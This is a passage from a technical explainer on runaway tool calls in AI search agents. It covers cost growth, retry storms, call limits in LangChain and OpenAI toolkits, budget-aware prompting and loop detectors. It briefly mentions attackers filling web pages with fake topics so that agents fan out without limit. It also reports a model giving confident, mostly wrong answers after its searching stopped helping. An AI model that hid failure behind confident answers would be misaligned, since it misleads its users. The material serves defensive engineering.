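The 0.7% obtained by dividing 47 by 6,549 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of agents that can run without a limit. The tool can't follow every custom scheduler or stopping rule, and it reads only Python. The projects were also public, and may differ from companies' private code. A confirmed fault means that the code would let the agent get stuck, whether or not it ever has.

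Runaway querying also happens outside these projects. An agent with a cap of 200 calls can waste 190 of them on useless searches, and IAL-Scan would correctly report nothing. Catching this waste requires monitoring the agent while it runs.

Liu ran a checker on 835 agent configurations from GitHub (the files in which developers list an agent's model, tools and settings) and classed 94.1% as structurally incomplete. This is much higher than the previous figure, but it includes faults unrelated to loops, such as a missing default route for a request. When the checker read only the configuration files, its precision was just 54%, since the missing part was often in the program's code. One research agent's file, for example, had no tool for ending the run, but the toolkit handled that itself. Precision rose to between 96% and 100% on two smaller samples when the checker also read the code.

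## How calls, costs and server load grow

A missing limit does no harm if the agent stops by itself after three searches. The damage depends on how readily the agent searches again, how much text it rereads each time, and how many further calls each call starts. Each of the three models below covers one of these factors. The models are simplified and use invented numbers, so they illustrate how growth works but don't predict how a particular agent will behave.

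### How long a run lasts

Suppose an agent always searches once, and after every search it searches again with the same probability *p*. The average number of searches is then

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

The chance that the run goes past *k* searches is p<sup>k</sup>.

| Chance of searching again | Average searches | Chance of more than 25 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 7% |
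| 0.95 | 20 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 78% |

When *p*, the probability that an agent searches again, is close to 1, a small increase in it makes the average run much longer. An agent with a 10% chance of stopping after each search looks much like one with a 1% chance over the first few searches, but the second runs ten times as long on average.

The constant *p* is a simplification. In practice, the chance of another search falls when the agent finds what it needs, and can stay high or rise when replies are inconclusive or the agent starts repeating itself. Pezzuti and colleagues recorded that the larger Search-R1's longest run on Researchy Questions lasted 85 rounds. With a constant *p* that gave the same average run length, the longest would have lasted about 30. On HotpotQA, the same agent's run lengths varied less than a constant *p* would predict.

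The average number of searches per run can also look modest when a few runs are stuck. If 95 runs out of 100 have a *p* of 0.5 and the other five have a *p* of 0.99, the average is only 6.9, but the five stuck runs make about 500 of the 690 searches.

### What each call costs

The model rereads the whole context at every step, so later calls cost more than earlier ones. Suppose the context starts at 5,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000. Over *n* model calls, the model reads

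5,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) tokens

A model reads 140,000 tokens over ten calls and 10.4 million over a hundred, about 74 times as many. At the earlier example's price of $1 per million tokens, ten calls cost 14 cents and a hundred cost $10.40. These figures are idealised because real search results vary in length, and they exclude the text the model writes and any search fees.

Prompt caching and context compression are two common techniques that change the total. With *prompt caching*, the provider stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins the same way. In the table, a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, and the caching column gives the number of full-price tokens that would cost the same. With *context compression*, the harness summarises the history, which in the table happens after every 20 calls, and continues from 10,000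 tokens. The compression column includes the tokens the model reads to write the summaries.

| Model calls | Neither technique | Caching | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | 35,000 | 140,000 |
| 100 | 10.4 million | 1.2 million | 3.0 million |
| 400 | 161.6 million | 16.9 million | 12.4 million |

Caching makes a long run much cheaper, but the cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Compression makes the cost grow in proportion to the calls, so it eventually saves more. However, compression loses some of the savings from caching, because the rewritten history no longer matches the cached one and the provider has to process it again at full price. Compression also saves less if the agent repeats steps that the summary left out.

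Compression also removes a natural stopping point. In this model, an agent without compression would fill a million-token context after 498 calls, having read 250 million tokens in total, and the next call would fail. With compression, the context never fills, so the run can continue indefinitely at a steady cost.

In its 2026 list of security risks, OWASP estimates that a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and about $0.50 by turn 100, or 500 times as much, according to SC Media. In the model above, the hundredth call reads only 41 times as much as the first. The difference could come from the size of the starting context. At $2 per million tokens, OWASP's figures would fit a context that grows from 500 tokens to 250,000.

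If the cost rises steadily between those two figures, the whole session costs about $25. OWASP warns about many such sessions, or very long ones, which together can cost hundreds of dollars. A limit on the size or rate of individual requests wouldn't catch this, because each request stays within the limit.

### When each call leads to several more

In a single chain of searches, each call leads to at most one other. Fan-out removes that restriction. Suppose each call leads to *m* further calls on average, and each of those does the same. The expected total, including the first call, is

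1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

as long as *m* is less than 1. At 0.5 the total is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. When *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value.

This is the clearest form of *instability*, the condition in which calls lead to further calls so readily that only an outside limit ensures the run ends at a tolerable length. A value just below 1 can also be unstable in practice, because few users would pay for an expected total of 10,000 calls, even though it is finite.

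A change in a tool's replies can be enough to cause instability. Suppose every page lists five related topics and the agent follows each with a probability of 0.15. Then *m* is 0.75 and the expected total is four calls. If the site starts listing ten topics per page, *m* rises to 1.5, even though the model and its prompt haven't changed. This is why Forcepoint expects a real attack through poisoned pages to cost far more than its capped simulation did.

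A limit on depth keeps the total finite, but the total can still be large. If every call leads to exactly three more, for five further levels, the system makes

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 calls

Allowing one more level would raise the total from 364 calls to 1,093. Two thirds of the 364 calls are at the deepest level, so removing that level would save more than any other change of the same size.

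An unstable system can still pass its tests. Suppose each call leads to two more with probability 0.6 and to none with probability 0.4, so *m* is 1.2. Two thirds of runs will die out, usually early, and the rest will grow until something stops them. If a developer tested this system three times, there would be about a 30% chance that every run finished without being stopped.

This simplified calculation keeps *m* the same at every level. In practice, *m* falls as the run continues if the search runs short of new topics, as it usually does. Sharing results between agents can also lower *m*, because they can skip work already done. But *m* may not fall if an agent keeps inventing new angles on a missing document or reads a page that an attacker has filled with fake topics.

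### How retries keep a server overloaded

The search service can answer only a limited number of these calls at once. When it slows down, some requests time out, and the programs that sent them try again. The retries add to the load and cause more timeouts, a pattern known as a *retry storm*. This can lead to a *metastable failure*, in which the service stays overloaded after the original cause is gone.

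In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that could answer 10 requests per second and normally received 5. If a client (the program sending the requests) got no answer within five seconds, it retried, up to five times. After five minutes at the normal load, the load rose to 15 requests per second for ten minutes, then returned to 5. The server failed to recover in the remaining half hour when its queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

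The longer queue does worse because of the timeout. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, and by then the client has given up and sent it again, so the server is processing requests that clients have already abandoned. With six attempts each, 5 new requests per second can become 30, three times what the server can handle. In a queue of 35, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, so requests that enter the queue are usually answered before the timeout.

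Whether a system recovers also depends on the size of the surge. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) shows the same simulated system recovering from one surge but getting stuck after another. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue was still full ten minutes after the load had fallen.

In Isaacs and colleagues' example, every client is limited to five retries, and the server still fails. Limiting each run caps the user's bill but doesn't necessarily prevent overload when thousands of runs share a service. Agents can also add a second layer of retries. If the harness makes up to six attempts per tool call, and the model responds to the final error by calling the tool three more times, one search can become as many as 24 requests. If the model also rewords the query each time, the service can't reuse an earlier answer.

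Retry storms have caused serious outages at large companies. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of them, and the outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. In over 55% of cases, engineers shed load as part of the recovery, for example by dropping requests. The incidents with known dates happened between 2011 and 2021, before search agents were common, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents could overload a service.

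Huang and colleagues also explain that many services are vulnerable from the start because they depend on a cache of earlier answers. A database that can answer 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if the cache handles 90% of them. If the cache handles only 80%, the database gets 600 requests per second, twice its capacity. Pezzuti and colleagues warn that caches may work less well for agents' queries than for people's, though they didn't measure the effect on a live service.

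There is some evidence of this for web pages. Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) reports that 57% of the pages AI systems requested to answer users' questions in January 2026 were not in the cache. Fastly suggests that people were asking about very recent or specific things, such as the weather or game scores. Those requests would be ordinary use and wouldn't involve a loop.

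### How much traffic comes from live retrieval

Fastly is a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of web pages and delivers them to visitors. Such networks can measure AI traffic across many sites, but most of that traffic is unrelated to agents. Training crawlers collect text to build models, and search crawlers build indexes. Only *fetchers*, which request pages while a user waits for an answer, are clearly doing live retrieval.

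*AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) gives a breakdown from Cloudflare's network for October 2026. The last column leaves out six countries with suspicious data.

| Purpose of the bot | Share of AI bot requests | Requests that got the page |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 43.6% | 62.7% |
| Mixed search and training | 39.3% | 71.3% |
| Search index | 11.6% | 56.0% |
| Live retrieval for a user | 3.9% | 24.4% |

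Live retrieval is a small part of AI traffic, and websites refuse much of it. Some of the refused requests may come from impostors using a known bot's name. When a genuine request is refused, the agent may try another page, so blocking could increase the number of calls. For AI bots in general, "too many requests" replies also rose from 0.6% of responses in February to 2.8% in October.

The shares depend on what counts as an AI bot. *AI Bots in Q2 2025* (Mathur and King, 2025) reports that fetchers made up about 20% of AI bot traffic on Fastly's network between April and July 2025. Fetcher traffic sometimes reached 39,000 requests per minute, enough to overwhelm an unprotected website even when no one intends harm.

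Live retrieval is growing quickly from this small base. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that it grew more than 21-fold between January and early December 2025, although its summary puts the increase at over 15-fold. Training crawlers at their peak still sent up to 32 times as many requests as live retrieval did. Digiday (2026) reports a newer count, from the security company DataDome, of 17.7 billion requests from AI agents in the second quarter of 2026, up 45%.

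Most of this growth probably comes from more people using AI. Lester (2025), in *AI Pulse*, found that requests from ChatGPT's and Perplexity's fetchers fall at night in most regions and rise again when people wake up, whereas an agent stuck in a loop would keep going overnight. Claude's fetcher showed no such rhythm, which could reflect scheduled work as easily as loops. Even traffic that follows a daily rhythm could include a small number of stuck runs.

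Bots put a heavy load on Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, but mainly not through live retrieval. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) attribute the growth in demand since early 2024 mostly to programs that collect training data. In slides from 2025, Wikimedia estimates that bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Those figures cover all bots, so they don't show how much of the load comes from live retrieval.

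Databases of research papers are closer to the tools that research agents query. The Scholarly Kitchen's *There's an Elephant in the Room but Not in Your Usage Reports* (2026) reports that an AI research tool typically turns one question into several searches, which is ordinary fan-out. Crossref's *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* (2025) reports about a billion requests per month to its database of publication records, triple the number five years earlier. Crossref tightened its limits in December 2025 after periods of instability, but it didn't blame AI.

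In June 2026, a single user who was evading those limits slowed down several of Crossref's services, according to its notice *Degraded performance on Public and Polite REST API* (2026). The notice doesn't identify the user's software. The paper archive arXiv had similar trouble in May. In *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, Maltzan (2026) reported very high use and server errors but didn't give a cause. A user replied that AI companies were presumably responsible.

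OpenAlex, another research database, was handling 1.5 billion calls a month by January 2026. Priem (2026), in *API keys required starting Feb 13 (and some new endpoints!)*, explains that it introduced a daily allowance of 100,000 free credits to match its limits to its costs. Looking up one record would use 1 credit and an ordinary search 10. A planned vector search, which matches meaning as the first RAG systems did, would use 1,000. At those provisional rates, the Ostrey Bridge agent's 60 searches would use 600 credits as ordinary searches but 60,000 as vector searches, more than half of a day's allowance.

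## Limits and budgets on tool calls

OpenAlex's daily allowance protects its servers, but a single stuck agent could still use up a developer's entire allowance. To protect users and other runs, the developer needs limits in the harness and must decide what to count, how high to set the limit, and what happens to the work when an agent reaches it.

### What each kind of limit leaves open

In the Ostrey Bridge example, a limit of ten tool calls per agent would have let all 60 searches run, because no agent made more than nine calls. A limit of 20 searches shared by all the agents would have ended the run partway through step 7.

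Other kinds of limit have gaps too.

| Limit on | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Model turns | The model makes many tool calls in one turn |
| Calls to one tool | The agent switches to another tool |
| Depth (how many levels of sub-agents can start more) | Each level starts dozens of sub-agents |
| Number of sub-agents | Each sub-agent searches for hours |
| Elapsed time | Parallel agents run up a large bill in minutes |
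| Tokens | Search fees, which are separate, keep growing |
| Money | A cheap model loops for days |

Most users want to limit spending, but the harness often can't determine a call's cost until the call finishes. If six sub-agents each start a ten-cent call when ten cents remain, the run overspends by 50 cents. The harness can prevent this by reserving the highest possible cost of each call before it starts. A spending limit also doesn't work if the account refills automatically. Albergotti's account bought another $5 of credit whenever it ran out, so the agent never stopped for lack of credit.

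The gap between turns and calls can be large in practice. nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum, describes a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. The limit counted *super-steps*, the rounds in which LangGraph runs a workflow. One model call takes a super-step, and so does one round of tool calls, however many of them run in parallel. A reply in the thread shows how to count them. If an agent makes *N* model calls and uses tools after all but the last, it takes

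1 + N + (N − 1) = 2N super-steps

including one to start the run. A limit of 25 therefore allows 12 model calls. If the developer adds a check that runs as its own step before every model call, the total becomes 3N and the same limit allows only eight. The reply therefore suggests limiting model and tool calls directly, at 15 and 60 for example, and keeping a super-step limit of 200 as a safety net against bugs.

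### Defaults in common toolkits

By default, LangChain doesn't limit an agent's tool calls, and its *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* doesn't limit model calls. Developers can set both limits, for a single run or a whole conversation. The table compares them with the built-in limits in LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

| Setting | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, tool calls | No limit | The model gets an error message and continues |
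| LangChain, model calls | No limit | The run ends with a standard message |
| LangGraph, super-steps | 25 | The run fails with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, model turns | 10 | The run fails with an error, unless the developer has supplied a fallback |

LangChain's tool-call limit is the weakest of these, because the model still decides when to end the run. In the *DeLoop* experiments, an agent proposed duplicate calls just as often when the harness refused to run them, so a developer who limits tool calls this way also needs to limit model calls. LangChain also offers stricter settings that end the run or raise an error.

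Neither numerical default is certain. The 10 comes from Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party reference, and may not match the current version. The 25 comes from LangChain's *Graph API overview*, which covers the JavaScript version of LangGraph, and LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the same number for Python. But krishnaik.in's *When a loop will not stop*, a lesson on a recent Python version, describes a default so high that a sensible program never reaches it. That seems inconsistent with a limit of 25, which allows only 12 model calls.

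Developers can avoid this uncertainty by setting the number themselves, but they should check that it takes effect. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set a limit of 100 that worked on a local computer, but the same program still failed at 25 on LangChain's hosting service. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a setting that replaces any limit below 25 with another value, so a developer who asks for 10 steps could get more. The lesson on krishnaik.in tests the limit by building a loop that can't end, setting the limit to 5 and seeing whether the program stops.

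### What happens to the work

Raising an error when an agent reaches its turn limit prevents further calls, but it can also lose the work already done. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that an agent reached its limit with some of the work apparently done. The developer couldn't retrieve a final answer or even the last tool result, and trying one more round produced the same error.

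Toolkits offer several ways to avoid this. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains how to return a prepared message instead of an error, such as one asking the user to narrow the request. LangGraph can save the run after each super-step, so the developer can recover the messages or resume with a higher limit. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps that lets a program stop early and return what it has so far.

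None of these gives the user an answer automatically. A prepared message contains no findings, and the saved messages are mostly raw search results. A better design reserves one last model call for writing up the results. Suppose the bridge agent has a limit of six searches:

1. After the sixth search, the harness stops running tool calls.
2. It calls the model once more, without the tool descriptions, and asks what the agent found, what it tried and what remains unknown.
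3. It sends the reply to the user, with a note that the search reached its limit.

After step 6 of the trace, the agent could write:

> I found no 2023 safety audit of the Ostrey Bridge. Four searches for it returned mostly the same pages, about tolls, closures and the bridge's opening. Two broader searches, on the council's engineering staff and on cable corrosion, found no audit either. The audit may not exist or may not be online.

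This is more useful than an error, and it requires one model call. The harness has to reserve enough time, money and context space for that call, or the call will fail too.

The instruction also has to let the agent report that it found nothing. When Zhang and colleagues forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after searching had stopped helping, most of its replies were not correct, and a user who saw only a confident reply could not have known this.

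The harness can also pause and ask the user whether to continue, showing the queries so far, the cost and what the agent plans to try next. A user who knows that the council never published the audit can end the search, and one who has seen a copy can tell the agent where to look. This only works if somebody is there to reply, so an overnight run still needs a reserved final step. Each approval should add a fixed number of calls. The run has no limit if a program approves every request automatically.

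### Effort rules in the prompt

A limit in the harness helps an agent plan only if the agent knows about it. Anthropic's prompts include rules of thumb that give its research agents a target from the start. Simple fact-finding gets one agent with 3 to 10 calls, a direct comparison might get two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each (20 to 60 in total), and complex research gets more than ten sub-agents.

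An agent applying the rules to the bridge request would first have to classify it as simple fact-finding, and after several failed searches it might reclassify it as complex. Anthropic says the rules prevent wasted effort on simple questions but gives no figures for their effect. The rules take almost no effort to add, but developers still need to back them up with an enforced limit.

### Why a larger allowance stopped helping

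The rules set how much an agent should search at the start. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested whether it helps to keep telling the agent how much of its budget is left. They gave agents separate budgets for searches and for opening web pages. The table shows how ordinary agents, which were told nothing about their budgets, did on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

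| Model | Allowance per tool | Average searches | Runs that used every search | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.8 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 14.0 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.8 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.9 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.9 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

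Raising the limit from 50 to 100 searches barely helped because few runs used even 50. The agents usually stopped on their own, either because they had found an apparent answer or because they were stuck. They were wrong roughly nine times in ten, so their problem was stopping too early rather than runaway querying.

### The Budget Tracker

Liu and colleagues' first remedy, the *Budget Tracker*, adds a short note after every tool result with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The prompt also explains how to adapt:

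| Allowance left | Searches at a time | Pages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | Up to 2–3 |
| 30–70% | 2–3 precise queries | 1–2 |
| 10–30% | 1 narrow query | At most 1 |
| Under 10% | One search or page, and only if essential | |

The prompt instructs the agent to answer "None" if it runs out of budget while still unsure. The tracker can't stop a run, so the harness still enforces the limits.

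With an allowance of 100, the tracker raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. A gain this small could be due to chance in any single test, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. Some of the improvement may come from the advice on how to search rather than from the count.

The tracker helped most clearly when the allowance was small. With ten searches and ten page visits allowed, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of questions correctly with the tracker, at a cost of 6.8 cents per question, and 10.3% without it, at 5.2 cents. The tracker therefore made the agent search slightly more and open more pages, and the extra spending produced more correct answers. Without the tracker, the model needed an allowance of 100 to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents per question.

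### BATS

The researchers then built a fuller system around the tracker, called *BATS* (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling). It works like this:

1. **Sort the clues.** The agent separates broad clues, which can produce candidates, from narrow ones, which can confirm or rule out a candidate. It starts with the broad ones.
2. **Keep a plan.** It writes a branching checklist and marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, with the searches and page visits used. It never deletes a step it has carried out, which helps it avoid repeating one.
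3. **Search.** After each tool result, it reads the remaining allowance and updates the plan.
4. **Check the answer.** When the agent proposes an answer, a separate prompt compares it with each clue in the question and labels the clue satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
5. **Decide what to do next.** If the answer satisfies every clue, BATS saves it and starts a new attempt. If a few clues remain open and there is enough allowance, it continues. If the approach has failed or would cost too much to rescue, it summarises what went wrong and tries another.
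6. **Choose an answer.** The run ends when either allowance runs out. A model then picks the best of the saved answers, or BATS returns the latest candidate if it has saved none.

The table compares the methods on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a limit of 100 calls per tool. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions about Chinese websites, and HLE-Search has 200 expert questions that require searching.

| Method | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
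|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12.6% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| With Budget Tracker | 14.6% | 32.9% | 21.8% |
| BATS, stopping at the first verified answer | 18.7% | 39.1% | 23.0% |
| Full BATS | 24.6% | 46.0% | 27.0% |

BATS almost doubled the ordinary agent's accuracy on BrowseComp, but it averaged 87 searches and 14 page visits per question and cost about $1.10, 11 times as much as the ordinary agent. Each additional correct answer cost roughly $8, which could be worthwhile for a legal team but too expensive for casual questions.

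BATS still did better when the ordinary agent's budget was also raised, which is a fairer comparison, by running it several times and taking the most common answer. On BrowseComp-ZH, the version of BATS that stops early reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while repeated runs of the ordinary agent needed more than 50 cents. Checking the answer seems to matter most on BrowseComp, where removing this step cut the early-stopping version's accuracy from 18.7% to 15.4%, and removing the plan cut it to 17.0%.

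Full BATS keeps searching until an allowance runs out, even when it already has a verified answer, so it doesn't reduce searching. It also suits questions that definitely have an answer, because the prompt for the final choice forbids "None" and a run with no verified answer returns its latest guess. In the search for the bridge audit, it could present some other document as the audit. A developer could keep the plan and the checks but stop the search at the first verified answer and allow the agent to report failure.

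These are 2025 models, and newer agents do far better on BrowseComp. The study's one newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was tested only on coding. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with useless search results also showed that knowing about a limit doesn't necessarily make an agent stop sensibly.

### The cost of a limit set too low

Any limit can cut off hard searches that would have succeeded. The coding test shows how large this loss can be. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash Preview 500 programming tasks with a limit on its total number of tool calls.

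| Limit | Solved without tracker | Cost per task | Solved with tracker | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 calls | 36.8% | 18.5¢ | 55.4% | 18.9¢ |
| 60 calls | 53.2% | 20.4¢ | Not tested | Not tested |
| 70 calls | 63.0% | 21.6¢ | 70.0% | 23.3¢ |

Without the tracker, raising the limit from 50 to 70 added about 3 cents per task and let the agent solve another 26% of the tasks. Each additional solution cost about 12 cents, so a limit of 50 was a poor way to save money. The agent averaged 46 calls under that limit, which suggests that many runs hit it while still making progress. The tracker recovered much of the loss without raising the limit, probably because it showed the agent when a run had to end.

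Results on search tasks from 2026 show a similar but smaller effect. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would lose 8–14% of correct answers. The same limit would probably make *Rufus-Air* much less accurate, since its correct runs averaged about 43 rounds. In an analysis of BrowseComp, Anthropic likewise found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. But it also found that switching to a better model improved performance more than doubling an older model's token budget did, so a higher limit isn't always the best use of the money.

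The objection therefore applies to low limits chosen by guesswork. It doesn't justify having no limit, because a developer can measure how many correct answers each limit would prevent.

### Setting a limit from successful runs

To do this, the developer runs the agent on a sample of typical requests with a high limit, and records the length of each run and whether the answer was right. Suppose an agent answers 200 questions with a limit of 100 searches and gets 150 right. The table below uses invented figures to show how lower limits would have changed these results, assuming that a run cut off by the limit gives no answer.

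| Limit | Correct answers kept | Total searches | Extra searches per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1,600 | – |
| 20 | 129 | 2,355 | 19 |
| 40 | 144 | 3,125 | 51 |
| 100 | 150 | 4,565 | 240 |

The last column matters most. Raising the limit from 40 to 100 takes 1,440 more searches and gains only six correct answers, because most runs that go past 40 searches fail. If a search costs one cent, including the tokens, each of those six answers costs $2.40. Raising it from 20 to 40 costs 51 cents per extra answer. A developer who values a correct answer at $1 should choose 40, which keeps 96% of the correct answers found at 100 and cuts searching by almost a third.

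The trial needs a much higher limit than the developer expects to choose. With a trial limit of 20, the 21 slower successes would have looked like failures, and 20 would have seemed high enough. The sample also needs many successful runs, because a handful can't show how long the rare slow ones take. Requests that differ greatly in difficulty need separate limits, since a limit that suits a literature review would let the bridge agent waste dozens of searches.

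The table slightly overstates the harm done by a limit, because a reserved final step would save some of the runs that the limit cuts off. An agent that can see its limit may also search differently, so the developer should repeat the test with the chosen limit, and again after changing the model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a limit of 30 searches cut off 9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs but 43% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

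## Detecting and interrupting a loop

A limit of 40 searches ends a run at the same point whether the agent has found 40 useful pages or the same page 40 times. To react sooner to repetition, the harness needs a *loop detector*, code that compares the agent's latest step with earlier ones to check whether it is making progress.

### Rules for detecting a loop

The simplest rule triggers when a call uses the same tool and arguments as one of the last few calls. A stricter version also requires the same observation. The harness can apply either rule by comparing text, which takes almost no computation.

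To detect reworded queries, the harness can apply the overlap measure from the query-log studies to either the words in two queries or the documents they returned.

More demanding detectors judge the content. The harness can count consecutive searches that produce no new evidence, but something has to decide what counts as evidence for the request. HALT uses a small model to decide this. The harness can also give a second model the request and the record of the run, and ask it whether the agent is still making progress.

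The table applies these rules to the lead agent's six searches in the Ostrey Bridge example. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Rule | Threshold | Fires at step |
|---|---|---|
| Same call | One earlier match | 2 |
| Same call and observation | One earlier match | 2 |
| Similar wording | 80% overlap with an earlier query | 2 and 3 |
| Overlapping documents | 60% overlap with an earlier search | 2, 3 and 4 |
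| No new evidence | Five searches in a row | 5 and 6 |
| Second model | A check after every four steps | Probably 4 |

The query at step 4 has only 38% word overlap with the first query but returns the same five pages, so comparing documents works better there than comparing words. At steps 5 and 6, where the queries and the pages are both new, only the evidence rule and the second model can help. Ending the run at step 5 would have prevented 55 of the 60 searches.

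At step 8, the lead agent starts more sub-agents with the same task as before. The same-call rule can detect this if the harness applies it to every tool. But a detector that checks one agent's history at a time will still miss queries repeated across sub-agents.

### A warning before the first repeat

All of these rules wait until the agent has wasted some steps. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for an earlier sign in agents that work through a computer's command line. They tracked *entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities:

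H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> · log p<sub>i</sub>

If a model gives five possible actions a probability of 0.2 each, the entropy *H* is 1.61. If it gives one action 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, *H* is 0.22. The researchers found that entropy began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started. Their detector compares the entropy of an agent's recent actions with that of runs without loops and tests whether the difference is statistically significant.

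This fits the earlier finding that a model's next-word predictions become more certain as a loop continues. However, low entropy can also mean that the right next step is clear. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities and a run long enough to show a trend. The bridge agent made its first exact repeat at step 2, which was too early.

### Detectors in working agents

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a loop detector that is on by default. It flags a run as stuck when the same call gets the same observation four times, when the same call fails three times, or when the agent alternates between two calls for six cycles. It also checks for several messages in a row without progress and for repeated errors about an overfull context.

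Gemini CLI (Google, 2025) counts repeated tool calls, checks for repeated passages of text, and periodically has a model judge whether the conversation is in a loop. koda_core, the library behind the coding agent Koda, copies the tool-call counter. According to comments in koda_core, Gemini CLI's threshold is five identical calls in a row. Koda's developers also write that Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection, but they cite no evidence.

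Other projects use similar rules. In *fix*, huaiyuWangh gave the coding agent Crush a rule that ends a run when the same call and result appear more than five times in ten steps. *LoopDetector*, part of AG2's toolkit for building agents, warns after three identical calls in a row.

The lead agent's searches in the bridge example would not have triggered any of these exact-match rules, because only one of them was an exact repeat. Gemini CLI's model-based check might have helped if it had run early enough. Exact-match rules suit a coding agent that keeps running the same command, but a search agent that rewords its queries also needs a check on documents or evidence.

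Detectors can also miss alternating calls. A counter of consecutive identical calls resets whenever the agent makes a different call, so an agent that switches between two searches never reaches the threshold. Pezzuti and colleagues' small agents often returned to old queries after trying new ones, which would also reset such a counter. Crush's ten-step window only partly solves this. If an agent alternates between two calls for ten steps, each appears five times, and the rule requires six. In huaiyuWangh's own tests, this pattern doesn't trigger the detector.

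*Tool-loop detection*, a page in the documentation for OpenClaw, another open-source agent, describes a detector that warns at 10 repeats, blocks the pattern at 20 and has an overall cutoff at 30. It is off by default, and OpenClaw recommends it mainly for smaller models. A separate guard, on by default, ends the run if the first three calls after the harness shortens an overfull context are identical and return the same result. This default is sensible because losing history makes even strong models repeat themselves.

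### False alarms

A loop detector can flag repeated calls that the user asked for. In OpenHands' demonstration, the user asks the agent to list a folder's files five times in a row, and the detector flags the run after the fourth listing.

Polling causes the same problem in ordinary work. An agent that checks a one-minute build every five seconds will get the reply "in progress" about 12 times, so a limit of four identical results would interrupt the agent long before the build finished. Small changes in the reply can also hide a real loop. Buildkite's tool reports how long a build has been running, so no two replies match, even if the build never finishes. When OpenClaw compares the results of commands, it ignores details such as running time. It has a separate detector for polling tools, which developers can turn off if it causes false alarms.

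When an agent pages through search results, only the page number changes between calls, so a rule based on similar wording will fire unless it treats the page number as part of the query. Koda compares only the first 200 characters of a call's arguments, so if the page number comes after a very long query, calls for five different pages can look identical.

OpenRouter, a service that connects applications to many companies' models, lets developers choose which arguments to compare for each tool, or exempt a particular call. Comparing only selected arguments can expose hidden loops, such as an agent that repeats a search with a new timestamp each time. OpenRouter counts several identical calls in one turn as a single attempt, because the model hasn't seen any of the results yet.

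Agents also repeat calls to verify their work. A coding agent, for instance, may run the same tests after every edit. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B with summarised histories, 30% of repeated calls returned something new, so a rule that ignored what a call returned would have wrongly flagged them. Near-duplicate calls occurred in 78% of tasks, so a detector that fired on the first one would have interrupted most runs.

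Ning and colleagues point out that a developer can't always tell a stalled search from a cautious check by reading the log alone. The developer can still estimate how often a rule would interrupt useful work by applying it to successful runs without letting it stop them. OpenRouter has an "observe" setting that records loops without interrupting them.

### Choosing an intervention

Once a detector fires, the harness can respond in several ways.

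| Response | When it may help | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model | The model has overlooked the repeat | The model ignores the warning |
| Return the earlier result | Nothing has changed since | The result is out of date |
| Block the call | The call is expensive or changes something | The model keeps requesting it |
| Remove the tool | The agent can answer with what it has | One more search would have succeeded |
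| Restart with a clean context | Old text is sustaining the loop | The agent repeats work it has no record of |
| Stop the run | Nothing else has worked | The user gets no answer |

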